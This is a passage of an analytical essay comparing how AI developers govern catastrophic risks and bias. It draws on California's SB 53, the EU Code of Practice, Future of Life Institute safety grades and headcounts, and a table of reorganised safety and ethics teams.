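Part of the remaining difference comes from the law. California's frontier AI act, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights, and govern their own use of the models, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Developers must also disclose their governance practices and be more open about how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

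The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the act a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The state doesn't choose the thresholds or tell companies whom to put in charge. Still, a company that must publicly describe its thresholds for catastrophic risk has a good reason to set some, and the act gives it no such reason to set one for bias. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that states are considering separate bills on companion chatbots and automated decision-making.

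The European Union goes further on who must do what. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way for companies to meet the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign it must assign four responsibilities for "systemic" risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Code presumes that a company complies if it assigns them like this:

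| Responsibility | Who should hold it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Executives who also run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who runs neither |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The scheme closely follows the three lines model. Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation fits the table awkwardly if Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, is the executive responsible for support and monitoring. But OpenAI may have given that duty to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer, and the Code allows other arrangements.

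A measure reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the company to describe in its full framework how it has divided these responsibilities. The company has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is such a summary, so the EU's AI Office may know who is responsible for each of OpenAI's four risks even though the public doesn't.

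The legal definition of systemic risk also helps explain why bias is missing. The Code lists non-discrimination among the risks that companies must consider, along with privacy and public mental health. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and bias usually isn't. In OpenAI's study, for example, the old GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the most stereotyped stories. A lawyer could therefore leave bias off the list and still think it important.

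*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that companies must manage four risks by default: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's four risks are the same. The list is good evidence of what European regulators require, but it shows little about what worries OpenAI's leaders.

The law can't be the whole explanation, because the companies began first. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, nearly two years before California's act. The EU's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement could start only a year later. OpenAI credits the evaluation group METR with first proposing policies of this kind. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on the Code, California's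 act and features common to companies' existing policies. Companies and regulators have evidently borrowed from each other.

The 2023 framework is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the 2026 one, because no law required it. The company was still under some outside pressure, since British ministers had asked leading developers for their safety policies that autumn.

In 2019 Google reviewed products for fairness but had no published threshold for weapons risk, because it had no model yet that could help anyone build a weapon. Anyone who applied the same argument then would have wrongly concluded that Google took unfairness more seriously than catastrophe.

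### Why a threshold suits a weapon better than a bias

Companies also have a practical reason to treat the risks differently. A threshold is most useful when a single failure could be disastrous and irreversible. If a model helps someone spread a dangerous virus, withdrawing the model the next day won't contain the virus. The company has to make a yes-or-no decision before it releases the model.

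Bias is usually a matter of frequency. A chatbot that gave 200 million answers a day and treated one group unfairly in one of every 2,000 would give 100,000 unfair answers a day. Halving the rate would be well worth doing, but it would still leave 50,000, and there is no obvious rate at which the model becomes unfit to release. Since every model has some bias, a threshold of zero would block them all. A developer may reasonably decide to keep measuring the rate and reducing it.

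The EU's Code makes a similar distinction. It requires companies to decide before release whether systemic risks are acceptable. Discrimination also appears in its rules on serious incidents, which apply after something has gone wrong. A company has 15 days to report its model's involvement in a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

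Harmful manipulation is a useful test of this explanation. It is on OpenAI's catastrophic list, but OpenAI has set no tiers for it, and Microsoft has set no thresholds for it either. Like bias, it tends to build up over many conversations and depends heavily on how people use the model. Both companies treat it more like bias than like a biological weapon, which suggests that the form of a harm, as well as its severity, affects whether companies set thresholds for it.

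The explanation has limits, though. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a threshold for harmful manipulation, so setting one is possible. Regulators have also set thresholds for gradual harms. In 1978 US employment regulators adopted a rule of thumb that a hiring process needs scrutiny if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.7 and the process fails the test. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but so are those for weapons, since "meaningful" help for a novice is also a matter of degree and OpenAI gives no number for it.

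A release threshold for bias would therefore be harder to justify, but still possible. A company could start with a single use, such as ranking job applicants, where it could borrow an existing legal standard. No leading developer appears to have published a release threshold for bias, which is still some evidence that developers give bias lower priority, though weaker evidence than it first seemed.

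### Grades and headcounts

The remaining premise is that companies deal with their most serious risks near the top. Executive attention is only one sign of how seriously a company takes a risk, and spending and staffing can suggest a different ranking. An airline's board may hear about crash risk every quarter and never about lost luggage, even though the airline employs far more people to deal with luggage. A company could also put a risk officer near the top mainly to reassure outsiders.

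If catastrophic risks come first in practice as well as on the chart, companies might be expected to handle them better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers a rough check. For its summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. The three leading companies received these grades in the four areas most relevant here:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
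|---|---|---|---|
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |

All three got lower grades for existential safety than for current harms. Existential safety covers preparation for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Of the other six companies, four also had a lower grade for existential safety, while xAI and Mistral failed both areas. In the earlier winter edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the same three companies each got a D for existential safety and grades between C- and C+ for current harms.

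However, the "Current harms" grade combines nine indicators, so it doesn't measure responsible-AI work specifically. Four are sets of benchmark tests that cover fairness, robustness, honesty and resistance to misuse. Three concern user privacy, watermarks on AI-generated material and whether customers can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. The other two, which the institute added in 2026, concern how a company responds to major safety incidents and how it governs military use of its models. A company could therefore raise its grade by improving its watermarks without making its models fairer.

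One reviewer described the area as "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute agrees that the assessment probably understates the problem, because benchmarks miss harms such as damage to education and delusions that chatbots encourage. Better coverage might lower the current-harms grades and narrow the gap.

The grades also measure results against a fixed standard, and one subject may be much harder than the other. A student who studies quantum mechanics four evenings a week and French one evening a week may still get a D in quantum mechanics and a B in French. Nobody yet knows how to control a machine much more intelligent than people, so a company could put most of its effort into that problem and still get a low grade.

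The comparison depends on the area chosen, too. The leading companies score about as well on safety frameworks and risk assessment, which also deal mainly with severe harm, as they do on current harms. Their low grades are for plans to control future systems, so those grades don't show that the companies neglect the weapons and cyberattack tests for which they have published thresholds.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. These reviewers may grade companies more harshly on existential safety than others would. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their model weights so that customers can add their own safety controls. On balance, the index is good evidence that owners and thresholds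 have not made companies ready for the worst risks, but weak evidence about which risks the companies care about more.

Headcounts would be a better measure of effort than the organisation chart, and the Future of Life Institute has asked companies for them. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (summer 2025), xAI reported three full-time technical staff in AI safety engineering and one in product safety. Devin Kim, the engineer now suing xAI, still worked there at the time. OpenAI replied that it had "multiple teams" but gave no number, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) declined to answer.

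That winter Z.ai reported 20 to 30 people across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. In summer 2026 it reported "10+" at a single safety centre. The number may not have fallen, because the second answer covers one team and has no upper limit. No other company gave a number in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but didn't say how many people were in them, and xAI didn't return the survey.

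In its 2026 answer, OpenAI listed Preparedness among its safety teams and projects. It had left Preparedness off a similar list the previous winter, when the post of head of Preparedness was vacant. A few months after the 2026 answer, the Financial Times reported that the team no longer existed.

Complete answers still wouldn't show which work comes first, because the institute asked about technical safety teams but didn't ask for a matching figure for people who work on bias. A company that reported 200 safety researchers could have 20 or 400 people working on fairness, privacy and abuse.

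### Three readings of the reorganisations

Changes over time may reveal more than a single chart, because a company that moves or closes a team has to choose what to give up. Three explanations of those choices are common: ethics work loses staff and influence to safety work, both give way to product deadlines, or companies absorb both into other teams, where the work continues under different managers.

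If companies prioritise frontier safety over ethics, we would expect them to cut ethics teams while protecting frontier safety teams. If deadlines are the cause, both kinds of team should suffer, especially when a company is rushing to launch. If companies are absorbing the work into other teams, most staff should keep their jobs and someone should still be doing the old task. The last two explanations can both be true of the same event, since a company in a hurry may move its risk staff into the teams that build the product.

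| What happened to staff | Team and date | Kind of work | Explanation favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Microsoft's Ethics and Society, March 2023 | Ethics | Deadlines, weakly, because Microsoft was laying off staff across the company |
| Dismissal | Meta's product reviewers, October 2025 | Privacy and integrity | None clearly, since software took over much of the work |
| Dispersal | Meta's Responsible Innovation, September 2022 | Ethics | Absorption, weakly, because Meta was also saving money |
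| Dispersal | Microsoft's Ethics and Society, October 2022 | Ethics | Deadlines |
| Dispersal | Meta's Responsible AI, November 2023 | Ethics | Absorption or deadlines, since most staff joined a product division |
| Resignations, then dispersal | OpenAI's Superalignment, May 2024 | Safety | Deadlines |
| Dispersal | OpenAI's AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Safety | Absorption |
| Dispersal | OpenAI's Mission Alignment, early 2026 | Neither clearly | Absorption |
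| Dispersal, disputed | OpenAI's Preparedness, July 2026 | Safety | Absorption |
| Transfer | Most of Google's Responsible Innovation, early 2024 | Ethics | Absorption |
| Transfer | Google Research's responsible-AI teams, April 2024 | Ethics | Absorption |
| Transfer | Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and Societal Impacts, March 2026 | Both | Absorption |
| Transfer | OpenAI's safety teams, July 2026 | Both | Absorption |
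| Transfer, planned | DeepMind's responsibility unit, August 2026 | Both | Absorption |

Absorption is the best fit in nine of the 14 rows, deadlines in three, and a contest between ethics and safety in none. The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. Two of the three rows that favour deadlines draw on accounts from insiders, a Microsoft vice president in a recorded meeting and Jan Leike when he left OpenAI. For most of the other rows, the main evidence of motive is the company's own explanation, and companies prefer to say that work is moving rather than shrinking. With more accounts from insiders, a different explanation might fit some of the nine better.

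The case that companies favour safety over ethics is stronger than the table suggests. In early 2024 Google split up its Responsible Innovation team at about the time DeepMind set up an AI Safety and Alignment organisation, whose main technical team was growing fast. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, and no ethics team is known to have received a comparable offer. A company can also favour one kind of work by hiring more people to do it, which a table of reorganisations would not show.

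Each example has a weakness. Google moved its ethics reviewers without reported layoffs, and DeepMind's new organisation also worked on bias. Bias research needs far less computing power than experiments on large models, and Superalignment reportedly never got the computing power OpenAI had promised. OpenAI has also closed or dispersed several safety units, which is hard to explain if safety work was taking priority. Hiring figures for both kinds of work could still support this explanation, but companies don't publish them.

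The case for deadlines has support beyond the two insiders' accounts. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to danger limits, and that some now take account of what competitors do. That also weakens the argument from thresholds, because a pledge constrains a company less if the company can suspend it when a rival moves ahead. But OpenAI interrupted training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, which delayed its schedule somewhat, so deadlines evidently don't always take priority, at least after a serious incident.

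Supporters of absorption can point out that most of the people in these teams kept their jobs. Meta's product reviews continued after it broke up both its teams, and Anthropic's weapons and society researchers now work in one institute. But, as at Microsoft and Meta, outsiders can't tell what happened to the work afterwards. If an ethicist joins a product team and spends 90% of her time on new features, the company still employs her and can truthfully say that it has embedded ethics in product development, but it has lost most of her ethics work.
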